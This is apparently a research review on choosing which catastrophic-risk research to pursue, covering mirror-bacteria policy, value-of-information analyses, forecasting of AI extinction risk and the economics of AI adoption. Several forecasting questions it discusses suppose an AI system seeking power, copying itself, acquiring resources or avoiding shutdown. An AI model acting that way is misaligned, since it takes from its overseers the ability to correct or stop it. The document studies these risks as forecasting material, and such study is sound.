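Nobody has shown that a mirror bacterium could infect anything. One set of slides from the National Academies workshop argues that it probably would not be an effective pathogen, because the molecules that bacteria use to attack people would no longer fit their targets. It would also have to compete with natural bacteria well adapted to their surroundings. The slides conclude that the risk of a catastrophe is hard to assess on the available evidence but is probably much lower than the warnings suggest.

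Adamala and colleagues reply in effect that a mirror bacterium might not need special traits to cause disease if the immune system barely responds to it. The disagreement depends on how badly immune defences would fail. The National Academies proceedings mention a study suggesting that some antibodies bind more readily to right-handed amino acids, the kind found in mirror proteins. The body might therefore be able to make antibodies against mirror bacteria, but nobody has tested this. Other scientists have suggested that immune systems might recognise the mirror versions of the sugar chains that cover cells.

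Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, argues that mirror bacteria are a remote prospect. In a 2025 commentary in Nature, Zhu pointed out that biologists have been able to extract the working parts of natural cells for decades, but no laboratory has used them to make all of a cell's essential components. According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Zhu and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature and say this research could have medical benefits.

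If mirror life is decades away, banning its creation has almost no downside today, because nobody could create it anyway. But limits on earlier steps could hold back useful drugs now to protect against something that may never become possible. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a summary of an expert roundtable held in January 2025, therefore stresses the difference between individual mirror molecules and anything that can replicate itself. Adamala and colleagues largely agree, and recommend no new restrictions on most work with mirror proteins and RNA. The two sides disagree most about research that lies between a single molecule and a cell.

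### Which questions to answer and which to leave

Adamala and colleagues support research on the danger of mirror bacteria, provided that it is open and requires neither the bacteria nor their key precursors. Besides being safe, a study should be able to change a decision. Participants in the National Academies workshop listed dozens of open questions, which differ greatly in how safely they can be studied and whether the answers could change a decision.

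Researchers could study how the immune system responds to mirror proteins by giving animals, or small pieces of lab-grown tissue, mirror proteins that experts had agreed were safe to use. They would learn how quickly the immune system reacts, whether it makes antibodies, and what happens after repeated exposure. Drug developers need this information anyway, and it could also affect how much governments spend on countermeasures and how strictly they limit early research. If the study used only molecules that laboratories already make, it would do very little to help anyone create a mirror bacterium.

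Testing how the immune system responds to mirror proteins is a proxy for testing mirror bacteria, and a bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one. If the immune system did not respond, there would be more reason to fear infection. A strong response would be only partly reassuring, because bacteria, unlike proteins, can multiply. The result might not apply to plants, or to insects, which do not make antibodies.

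Workshop participants proposed surveying the bacteria and viruses that normally live in soil, rivers and oceans, to help judge whether mirror bacteria could survive in nature. Ecologists could combine the survey with measurements of nutrients that have no handedness to estimate how much food and competition a mirror bacterium would encounter. If food were scarce almost everywhere, ecological collapse would seem less likely. But the estimate would rely on organisms that exist today, and a mirror bacterium might behave differently. The survey would also help with surveillance, because nobody can recognise an unusual organism without knowing what is normally there. It would add almost nothing to anyone's ability to build a mirror cell.

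A third question is how much work would remain to create mirror bacteria after a laboratory made a mirror *ribosome*. Ribosomes build proteins, and nobody has yet made a complete mirror one. Some workshop participants thought that major obstacles would remain even then, while another suggested that the mirror ribosome might be a red line. The answer matters a great deal for policy because it would show how early restrictions have to begin. But the direct way to find out is to make a mirror ribosome, and if few obstacles remain after that, the experiment itself would remove one of the main barriers. This question is better left to theoretical analysis, even though the answer would be less certain.

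Work on safeguards is harder to classify. Participants asked how artificial cells of either handedness could be made harmless, and researchers could study this in ordinary cells without creating mirror ones. Success would reassure someone who fears only accidents, but it should not change the mind of someone who fears that others will remove the safeguards.

### Deciding in advance where to stop

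The *Science* article left many researchers unsure which early work was still acceptable. Evans, Callender and three colleagues propose to settle this by choosing barriers in advance, in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (2025). All five agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and two of them had signed the *Science* article. They picture research as a slope, with ordinary biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom. Researchers may work freely above the current barrier but must stop when they reach it. Scientists and the public then review the risks and benefits, and either keep the barrier or choose another one further down.

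A good barrier has to be clear enough that everyone knows when someone has crossed it, and there must be a reason to stop there instead of a little further on. Evans and colleagues point to the line between changing the genes of an existing person and making changes that their descendants will inherit, which they say has held for 50 years. By contrast, a rule that allows gene editing only for "serious" diseases is weak, because people can keep stretching the word. They suggest five possible barriers for mirror life:

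| Stop before making | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome from scratch | Stops progress towards a mirror one very early | Gives up useful research on ordinary proteins and drugs |
| A mirror ribosome | Crossing is obvious, and ordinary biology can continue | Gives up a possible way of making mirror drugs |
| A membrane enclosing mirror machinery | Without an enclosure there is no cell | Very close to a mirror cell, and hard to enforce once people have invested in going further |
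| A mirror cell that can reproduce | The public easily understands the danger | Researchers have little reason to come this far if they cannot continue |
| A mirror cell that can live outside the laboratory | Targets the escape that people fear | Relies on safeguards that could fail |

Evans and colleagues do not insist on any of these, but they suggest that the mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now.

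In their *Science* article, Adamala and colleagues want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell, and to consider monitoring sales of some mirror-image materials. Banning only the finished bacterium would be simpler and would interfere less with other research, but laboratories could then do everything short of the last step, which might be easy by then. Evans and colleagues complain that the article says little about where to draw the line. That is a little unfair given these two proposals, though the article does not settle which side of the line the mirror ribosome falls on.

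The main weakness of decision points is that they restrain only people who accept the rules. A physical scientist at RAND, an American research institute, argues in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply to Evans and colleagues, that people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot currently do all the necessary research themselves and could succeed only if legitimate laboratories did most of it for them. The scientist therefore wants a "firebreak", a gap between permitted research and mirror bacteria too wide for such people to cross, even if it means losing some beneficial work.

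Suppose that ten laboratories could build a mirror bacterium, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of doing so despite a ban. The total risk is about 0.1% a year. If published research makes the work easy enough for 1,000 laboratories, the total rises to almost 10% a year, even though each laboratory is no more likely to break the ban. A review committee cannot withdraw published findings, even if it halts the next experiment.

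A committee that judges one step at a time could also approve a series of steps that it would have rejected as a whole, just as a laboratory can get around a risk ceiling by dividing up a dangerous test. To avoid this, the committee could ask at each decision point whether the next step is safe and how much easier it would make the remaining steps. Decision points are then compatible with a firebreak, provided that the first decision point comes early enough.

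The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop whose organisers propose another version of the idea. Their "evidence gates" are scientific milestones, chosen in advance, that would each trigger a new assessment. Low-risk research would continue, while work on self-replicating systems would face restrictions. Participants were divided on whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at mirror organisms at this stage, with 27% in favour, 31% against and 42% unsure, but 80% thought that governments should already be considering regulation.

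### UNESCO, the National Academies and RAND

In July 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee released a draft report recommending a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. At the National Academies workshop that September, the bioethicist Alta Charo observed that nobody could enforce such a moratorium. She also cited the debate over editing human embryos, in which the organisers of a 2015 summit called for a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus" but did not define one. Charo said that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is effectively a prohibition.

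The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested and paid for the workshop. The National Academies do not endorse the views in the proceedings. The workshop did not produce a common position, but several participants thought that mirror molecules offered considerable benefits at little risk, that the evidence about self-replicating mirror cells was too thin for a proper threat assessment, and that researchers needed clear technical milestones at which to stop.

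The virologist Michael Imperiale suggested judging experiments by whether they would clearly benefit humanity, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether scientists could do them safely. Gerald Epstein of RAND objected that these questions were not enough if an experiment could credibly end multicellular life on Earth. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify an experiment that *clearly* posed such a risk, and said he had meant the questions for the whole range of mirror research. Neither said what to do when such a risk is credible but far from clear, as it is with mirror bacteria.

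In RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) call for preventing the creation of mirror bacteria altogether. They argue that governments cannot rely on adjusting the rules as the science develops, because there are few reliable early signs of danger and the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. They want the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying to. They reject secrecy as infeasible and destabilising.

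This objection counts more against waiting for signs of harm than against decision points, which don't depend on such signs. A committee can see that a laboratory is about to make a mirror ribosome without knowing whether a mirror bacterium would be dangerous. But a committee can do this only if laboratories disclose their work, which is one reason RAND emphasizes openness so strongly.

Few binding rules exist so far. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, while Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) states that governments had not yet set out policy responses. However, *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*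 (2026) reports that the British government has promised to work towards identifying and reducing the risks, and that an American and a Chinese arms control organisation have jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror organisms.

### Could more evidence change the decision?

Adamala and colleagues say they would reconsider if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger, but they don't say how much evidence would be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a mirror bacterium would bring a benefit of 1 if harmless and a loss of 1 million if dangerous. Creating it would then be worthwhile only if the evidence put the probability of danger below about one in a million.

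Suppose someone now puts that probability at 10%, and each safe study has a result that is ten times as likely if mirror bacteria are harmless as if they are dangerous. Five such results would reduce the probability to about one in 900,000, which is still slightly too high, so it would take six. This assumes that the studies are independent, which they probably would not be, because none of them would involve a living mirror cell. If there is a 1% chance that every proxy experiment would look reassuring even if mirror bacteria were dangerous, no number of studies could reduce the probability of danger below about one in 900.

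Safe research is therefore unlikely to justify creating a mirror bacterium unless it shows that the benefits are far larger, or the possible harm far smaller, than anyone now expects. An alarming result would not change the decision not to create one.

The same research could still change decisions about earlier steps. Suppose a ban on mirror ribosomes would lower the chance that anyone ever creates a mirror bacterium by 0.1 percentage points, but would also prevent medical research valued at 10.

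```
value of the ban = 0.001 × P(danger) × 1,000,000 − 10

at P(danger) = 10%:            100 − 10 = 90
at P(danger) = 1 in 900:       1.1 − 10 = −8.9
```

At a 10% probability of danger, the ban does much more good than harm. After the reassuring studies, it would do more harm than good, although creating the bacterium itself would still be unacceptable. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the choice of which technologies to control still needs much more discussion, and studies of immune responses and natural environments could be most useful for making that choice.

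## Which forecasts about catastrophe to make: asteroids, nuclear war and AI

Unlike research on mirror life, searching for asteroids or forecasting a nuclear war rarely adds to the danger. Such studies still take time and money, and there are far more questions than people to answer them. Researchers can favor the questions that would most improve spending on protection, or those whose answers would most change forecasters' minds. These two methods can rank the same questions very differently.

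### What research could save

In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) judges research by how much it could save on protection against global catastrophes, which are events that would seriously harm or destroy civilisation. The main example compares two protective measures. Tracking asteroids and deflecting any on course for the Earth would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion. Storing a year's food for seven billion people, at 70 cents a day each, would cost about $1,800 billion. Deflection works only against asteroids that astronomers can detect in advance, while stored food could help people survive anything that ruins harvests worldwide, including a nuclear war.

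Barrett assumes that each measure would cut the risks it applies to by between 10% and 90%, and gives each hazard a range of probabilities:

| Hazard | Chance of a global catastrophe per year | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Bright asteroids not yet found | 0.25 to 1 in a million | 0.6 in a million |
| Dark comets | 0 to 27 in a million | 8 in a million |
| Nuclear war | 0 to 1,000 in a million, most likely 100 | 370 in a million |

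The figure for asteroids is low because astronomers have found about 85% of the large bright ones, and none of those has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. The comets reflect so little light that telescopes might not detect one until it was already heading towards the Earth.

If nuclear war counts, food storage is the better buy on average. Each billion dollars spent on it would lower the annual risk by about 0.1 in a million, compared with 0.04 in a million for deflection. If only asteroids and comets count, food storage achieves just 0.002 in a million, and deflection is better. But the ranges are so wide that either choice could be wrong. Barrett simulated 10,000 cases, drawing a value from every range each time, and calculated what it would be worth to know the true values before choosing:

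```
value of research = average of [ C_before × (R_after / R_before) − C_after ]
```

C is the cost of a measure and R is how much it reduces the annual risk. "Before" refers to the measure that looks best without research, and "after" to the one that turns out to be best.

Suppose a government plans to store food, and research then shows that nuclear war is much less likely than it feared. Food storage would now lower the annual risk by only 30 in a million, and asteroid deflection would lower it by 0.3 in a million. At food storage's cost per unit of risk reduction, a reduction of 0.3 in a million would cost $18 billion ($1,800 billion × 0.3/30). Deflection provides the same reduction for $7.5 billion, so the research was worth $10.5 billion.

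Averaged over all the cases, perfect research is worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. The values differ because research would change the choice more often with nuclear war included. Deflection then turns out to be better in 20% of cases, whereas without nuclear war, food storage turns out to be better in only 0.1%. The formula gives zero whenever the choice stays the same, so the $400 million must come from that 0.1%, with an average saving of about $400 billion each time. The figure is rather fragile because it depends on only about ten of the 10,000 simulated cases. Barrett describes the inputs as illustrative and notes that later sky surveys have often lowered the estimated risk of an impact.

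### When research is worth nothing

A government with enough money to buy both measures whatever the research found would gain nothing from learning which is more cost-effective. Barrett writes that research could still have some value even if the best option is expected to stay the same, as long as the research is cheap and reduces the uncertainty enough. But there must still be some chance that the research changes which option the government chooses or how much it spends.

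Research is also worthless to a government that would buy neither measure. Barrett's rule cannot identify this case, because it ranks measures by protection per dollar without comparing the value of that protection with its cost. Barrett omits this comparison deliberately, since published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. Over 30 years, deflection would reduce the total risk by about 9 in a million. At the lowest published value, that reduction is worth less than $90,000, while deflection would cost $7.5 billion. Deflection would pay for itself only if preventing a catastrophe were worth about $860 trillion, or roughly $110,000 for each of eight billion people.

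### Asking experts what would change their minds

Unlike asteroids, the ways in which AI might end humanity can't be counted, so the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, has looked for earlier events that would make people more or less worried about AI. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events leading to a final outcome, with a probability at each branch.

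In each one-hour interview, the researchers first asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewee then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030, picked the most informative one, and said how it would change the first estimate. The interviewee usually repeated this for 2050 and 2070, and earned $1,000 for a question found to be among the most valuable.

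The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for someone to settle later. For example, "AI locks people out of control of their own lives" became a list of conditions, one of which is that AI systems stop at least 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election. Eight superforecasters rated each question in about a minute. The researchers used these ratings, and some from colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose a shorter list. In the end the superforecasters rated 13 of the 75 again, spending about 20 minutes on each.

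All this was slow and expensive. Developers have since used language models to generate more than a thousand usable forecasting questions at a time from news articles and topics. This should make questions cheaper to write, but someone still has to judge which ones matter.

### How much uncertainty an answer removes

To score a question, McCaslin and colleagues compare a forecaster's probability of extinction now with the probabilities the forecaster would hold after each possible answer. They measure the size of each change with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It gives the penalty, in bits, for continuing to believe q when the right probability is p:

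```
D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

share of uncertainty removed =
    [ P(yes) × D(p_yes‖p_now) + P(no) × D(p_no‖p_now) ] / entropy of p_now
```

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise this to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% is 10%. The change to 30% counts for 0.222 bits and the change to 5% for 0.024 bits:

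```
(0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024) / 0.469 = 0.0636 / 0.469 = 13.6%
```

The answer would therefore remove 13.6% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average. The numerator of this fraction, which McCaslin and colleagues call the "value of information", is really an expected information gain, because the calculation doesn't include any decision.

Dividing by the entropy makes it possible to compare people with very different starting points. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so even a perfect answer would score badly without the division. But averaging the resulting percentages gives equal weight to someone with almost no uncertainty and someone with a great deal.

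### Nine times as informative

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten AI questions that had attracted many users on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting websites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews removed nine times as much uncertainty on average (p = .025). The later ones removed eleven times as much, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10). The experts rated some of the questions too:

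| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response does not reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or housing | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
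| Specialists think a pathogen could cause extinction and be made cheaply | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and reliably aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence (best website question) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |

The comparison is biased towards the interview questions, because most of the 13 had already done well in a first round of ratings. The website questions had only been popular, often because people care about the events. The researchers also picked two interview questions at random from the lower half of the first round. The superforecasters gave these scores of 0.26% and 0.02%, no higher than the scores of the better website questions. A fairer test would have let the same people search the websites for informative questions too.

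The top scores also depend on very few people. Seven superforecasters rated the question about a million deaths, and one strong opinion accounts for much of its 6.34% score. For the question about people being shut out of banking and voting, one person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By those estimates, the question would remove 25% of this person's uncertainty about extinction. The published average is 3.55%, so the other seven raters must have averaged about 0.5%. Every question had at least one rater who would have learned little or nothing from it, and no two of the interview questions had significantly different scores. McCaslin and colleagues advise readers not to put much weight on the rankings.

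The forecasts were also unstable. When seven of the superforecasters later considered combinations of four events, their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, up from about 0.25% in the earlier survey. Two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates, and the other five had not changed theirs. None of the questions had been settled in the meantime, though other AI news may have influenced them. Many participants also struggled to give consistent answers. Some implied that the event and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all.

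### Whether an answer would settle an argument

The experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, nearly 70 times the superforecasters' first figure. A question that changes both groups' minds by the same amount would leave them as far apart as before. The institute therefore uses a companion measure, the *value of discrimination*, for how far an answer would narrow a disagreement. For two people with probabilities a and b, it takes

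```
disagreement = D(a‖b) + D(b‖a)

value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement after the answer
```

The calculation includes both D(a‖b) and D(b‖a) because nobody knows which of the two people is right. They also disagree about how likely the event is, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise.

In an invented example, a sceptic gives extinction a 1% chance and a worried expert gives it 20%:

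| | Sceptic | Expert | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 10% | 50% | |
| Extinction risk now | 1% | 20% | 0.88 bits |
| Extinction risk if the event happens | 5.5% | 35% | 0.95 bits |
| Extinction risk if it does not | 0.5% | 5% | 0.15 bits |

The compromise gives the event a 25% chance, so they can expect a disagreement of 0.35 bits afterwards, 60% less than now. They would disagree slightly more if the event happened, but much less if it didn't.

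This question works well because the two people disagree about how likely the event is. If they gave it the same probability, the average gap between their extinction forecasts could not fall below the present 19 percentage points, however they interpreted the answer, because each person's forecasts after the answer must average out to that person's forecast today.

In spring 2023, for a study called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about the danger (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. They discussed their reasons and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions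 was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that a leading AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The study was later published in the journal *Risk Analysis* (*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg, 2025).

One possible reason is that the two sides expect fairly similar things in the next few years. In the conditional trees survey, superforecasters gave the events an average chance of 30% of happening by 2030, and experts gave them 42%. The two sides are also closer over long periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. For a broader set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing,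 the sceptics' median over that period was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. If much of the disagreement is about how fast things will happen, forecasts that can be checked by 2030 are unlikely to settle it.

### Answers that come too late

The superforecasters' most informative question gets a "yes" only after AI has killed more than a million people and a panel of experts has judged the world's response ineffective. That would be a warning result, because humanity could still act on it, but it would come after a terrible loss of life. A "no" would be reassuring, but nobody could be sure of it until 2050.

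The scoring formula does not include a question's due date. The 2050 question scores 6.34%, and the 2030 question about banking and voting scores 3.55%. If an answer is useless once the important decisions have been made, the 2050 question is better only if its answer is at least 56% as likely as the 2030 answer to arrive in time. The experts face a harder choice, because for them questions due between 2040 and 2070 removed 5.9% of the uncertainty on average, and questions due by 2030 removed only 0.63%.

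Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recognise that the questions that matter most may take decades to settle, while those that can be settled quickly may not matter much. They propose using groups of early indicators, each related to the long-term outcome but not too closely to one another. Forecasts can also be useful before the outcome is known. If forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a million deaths from 6% to 20% after a series of smaller accidents, governments could act before anything on that scale happened. This helps only if the forecasters notice the right signs, though they can still practise on questions that are settled sooner.

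Like the bird flu papers, a few forecasts could help people who want to do harm. One survey question is whether a pathogen capable of causing extinction could be made for under $5 million. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want forecasting tournaments to screen out questions that carry this danger.

### Answers that change nothing

A large change in belief doesn't always change a decision. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of its current value, and extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units. At a 10% risk, the programme saves 10 units on average. Answering the question that removes 13.6% of the uncertainty would change this estimate to either 30 units or 5.

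If the programme costs 1 unit, the government should pay for it whatever the answer, so the question is worth nothing. If it costs 8 units, the government should drop it after a "no", which avoids a loss of 3 units. A "no" has an 80% chance, so the question is then worth 2.4 units. In a different example, a forecaster starts at 1.1% and would move to 1.3% or 0.9%, with equal chances. The answer would remove only 0.3% of the uncertainty, but it can change the decision on the programme costing 1 unit, which is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%.

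Barrett starts from a list of measures and their costs, so the result shows which answers would change the choice of measures. The institute starts from beliefs, which is easier when nobody has agreed on the measures. McCaslin and colleagues plan to ask forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most, but only as a later step, so a question that scores badly on information could be dropped before anyone has considered which decisions it might affect.

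Even a very important event could score zero. After a serious AI accident, people might conclude that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, but also expect governments to impose strict controls. If the two effects cancelled out, forecasts of extinction would stay the same and the accident would score zero, even though the risk would have risen without the controls.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised a similar objection to one of its findings. The experts thought extinction about 1.9 times as likely if AI systems shut many people out of banking or voting, but the reader suggested that such an event might instead reduce the risk by alarming governments into acting. The institute replied that its sample was very small and that this kind of harm might not provoke much of a response. In the *Roots of Disagreement* study, the worried group had said that accidents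 causing many deaths or great damage would make them less worried about extinction, mostly because such accidents might alarm governments into acting.

To separate the two effects, forecasters would have to estimate the risk after an accident both with and without new controls. Their estimates would still depend on how the questions were worded. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying of a disease, so a forecaster might expect more deaths in a year with a mask rule than in one without, even if masks save lives. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and suggests asking instead what would happen if the government introduced the rule immediately and everything else stayed the same for the time being.

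### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasting tournaments normally compare predictions with what happened and reward the most accurate. Under the *Brier score*, for example, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This encourages honesty, but not if the event would kill everyone involved. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a 10% chance and reports r:

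```
if the score always counts:               0.9 r² + 0.1 (1 − r)²    lowest at r = 10%
if the score counts only after survival:  0.9 r²                   lowest at r = 0
```

Only survivors can receive a reward for a forecast about extinction, so a forecaster's best strategy is to report a probability of zero. Bets have the same problem because nobody can collect winnings after extinction. Manifold nevertheless has a question on whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. Anyone who bets on "no" may have to wait until 2100 for the winnings.

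Two people could partly avoid this problem by having the sceptic pay first. The sceptic would give the pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist would repay a larger sum in ten years if humanity survived. A pessimist who put the chance of extinction in that time at 10% would agree to repay up to $111, ignoring interest. But even with no risk of extinction, 3% annual interest would raise the repayment on $100 to $134, so the terms would depend more on how much each side wanted the money now than on how likely they thought extinction was.

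One could also give more weight to people whose short-term forecasts prove accurate. In the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both forecasts were far too low, though the experts' was closer. This single result doesn't show who is right about extinction. Superforecasters also expected advances in capability to hardly change their extinction forecasts. They estimated that learning whether AI would match human intelligence by 2040 would remove only 0.14% of their uncertainty.

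The conditional trees have not yet had a real test, because most of the 75 questions will not be settled until 2030 or later. The earliest has a 2026 deadline and covers, among other things, whether AI systems alone have written at least three published academic review articles. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the forecasters again as questions are settled, to see whether they change their minds as much as they said they would.

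### Predicting the other forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. They can pay prizes within days, based on how close each prediction was. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a search for a common meeting point. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the safest answer is one's own best estimate of it.

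Karger and colleagues give an example of where this could go wrong. Three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win only if all three answers match. They would win with any of these numbers if everyone chose it. But if two of them know that the third always does the serious work, and expect that the same work would lead them to the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

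In one experiment, forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the real outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by how many Covid-19 deaths they would prevent. Karger and colleagues consider the ranking sound even in hindsight. Their paper had not been peer reviewed.

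The method discourages people from mentioning something only they know, because doing so would move their forecast away from the group's. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

Large teams don't help if everyone makes the same mistake. A forecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 5%, but expects the other group's median to be 0.3%, gets the best score by answering 0.3%. Karger and colleagues reply that there is little reason to expect bias from people with strong records. But those records come mostly from forecasting events within a year or two, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only where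 they also improve forecasts that people can check. The Covid-19 and short-term results meet that condition better than any forecast for 2100 could.

Forecasters disagree so much about AI that the result would depend heavily on which of them were chosen. Two groups of sceptics would earn prizes for answers near 0.12%, and two groups of worried experts for answers near 20%, so neither side would have a reason to reconsider. Putting both kinds of forecaster in each group would not solve the problem. In a group of six sceptics and five worried experts, the median would be one of the sceptics' forecasts. Replacing one sceptic with another worried expert would make the median one of the experts' forecasts, perhaps a hundred times higher, without anyone having learned anything new about AI.

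## Training and testing advanced AI systems

Forecasters disagree about AI partly because nobody has seen what the next systems will do. Developers find out by training a more capable system, testing it and releasing it to customers. Each step is an experiment with a technology that may be dangerous, and the experiment itself can create some of the danger.

### Waiting for bad news

Economists have mostly studied the release of AI systems. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy whose sectors can switch one at a time from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots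 even after learning that they harm students.

The case for gradual adoption is that each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is on its way, as with the legacy in Liski and Salanié's model.

Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts at 20%, with an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming. A disaster would cost a sector one to five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Each sector should wait until its gain from switching exceeds its expected loss from being stuck, so the most dangerous sectors should switch last. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Their formula gives these adoption rates for two versions of the new one:

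| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using AI, if it improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors using AI, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

A technology that improves faster eventually spreads more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster and, when growth is high, a short delay loses little compared with the value of the whole future. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this result to damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

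Private firms would adopt advanced AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since a social media platform can profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody has to use AI to learn about it, and the timing of the disaster doesn't depend on whether any sector has adopted it. They say they assume this mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption might in practice increase the risk or speed up learning.

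### When only use reveals the harm

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) considers the opposite assumption, that adopting AI is how we learn whether it is harmful. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and zero adoption reveals nothing. Gans calls this "learning by doing" and calls evidence that arrives without adoption "lab learning".

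Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If the planner can withdraw AI after discovering harm, then

```
value of full adoption = b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b
```

The last term is the benefit of continuing if AI proves harmless. Adoption is worthwhile if μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The manuscript, Gans (2024), prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.)

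Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. A planner who couldn't learn from using AI would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below 25%. For a planner who can learn from using it, the limit rises to 39%. At 35%, this second planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period but gain 0.585 in the second.

The next table uses Gans's payoffs with the same numbers to show how much AI the planner should adopt in the first period. The results for lab learning are based on a 50% chance that laboratory tests reveal harm.

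| Chance that AI is harmful | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all | all | all | all |
| 20% | all | 69% | all | none |
| 27% | all | 45% | none | none |
| 35% | all | none | none | none |

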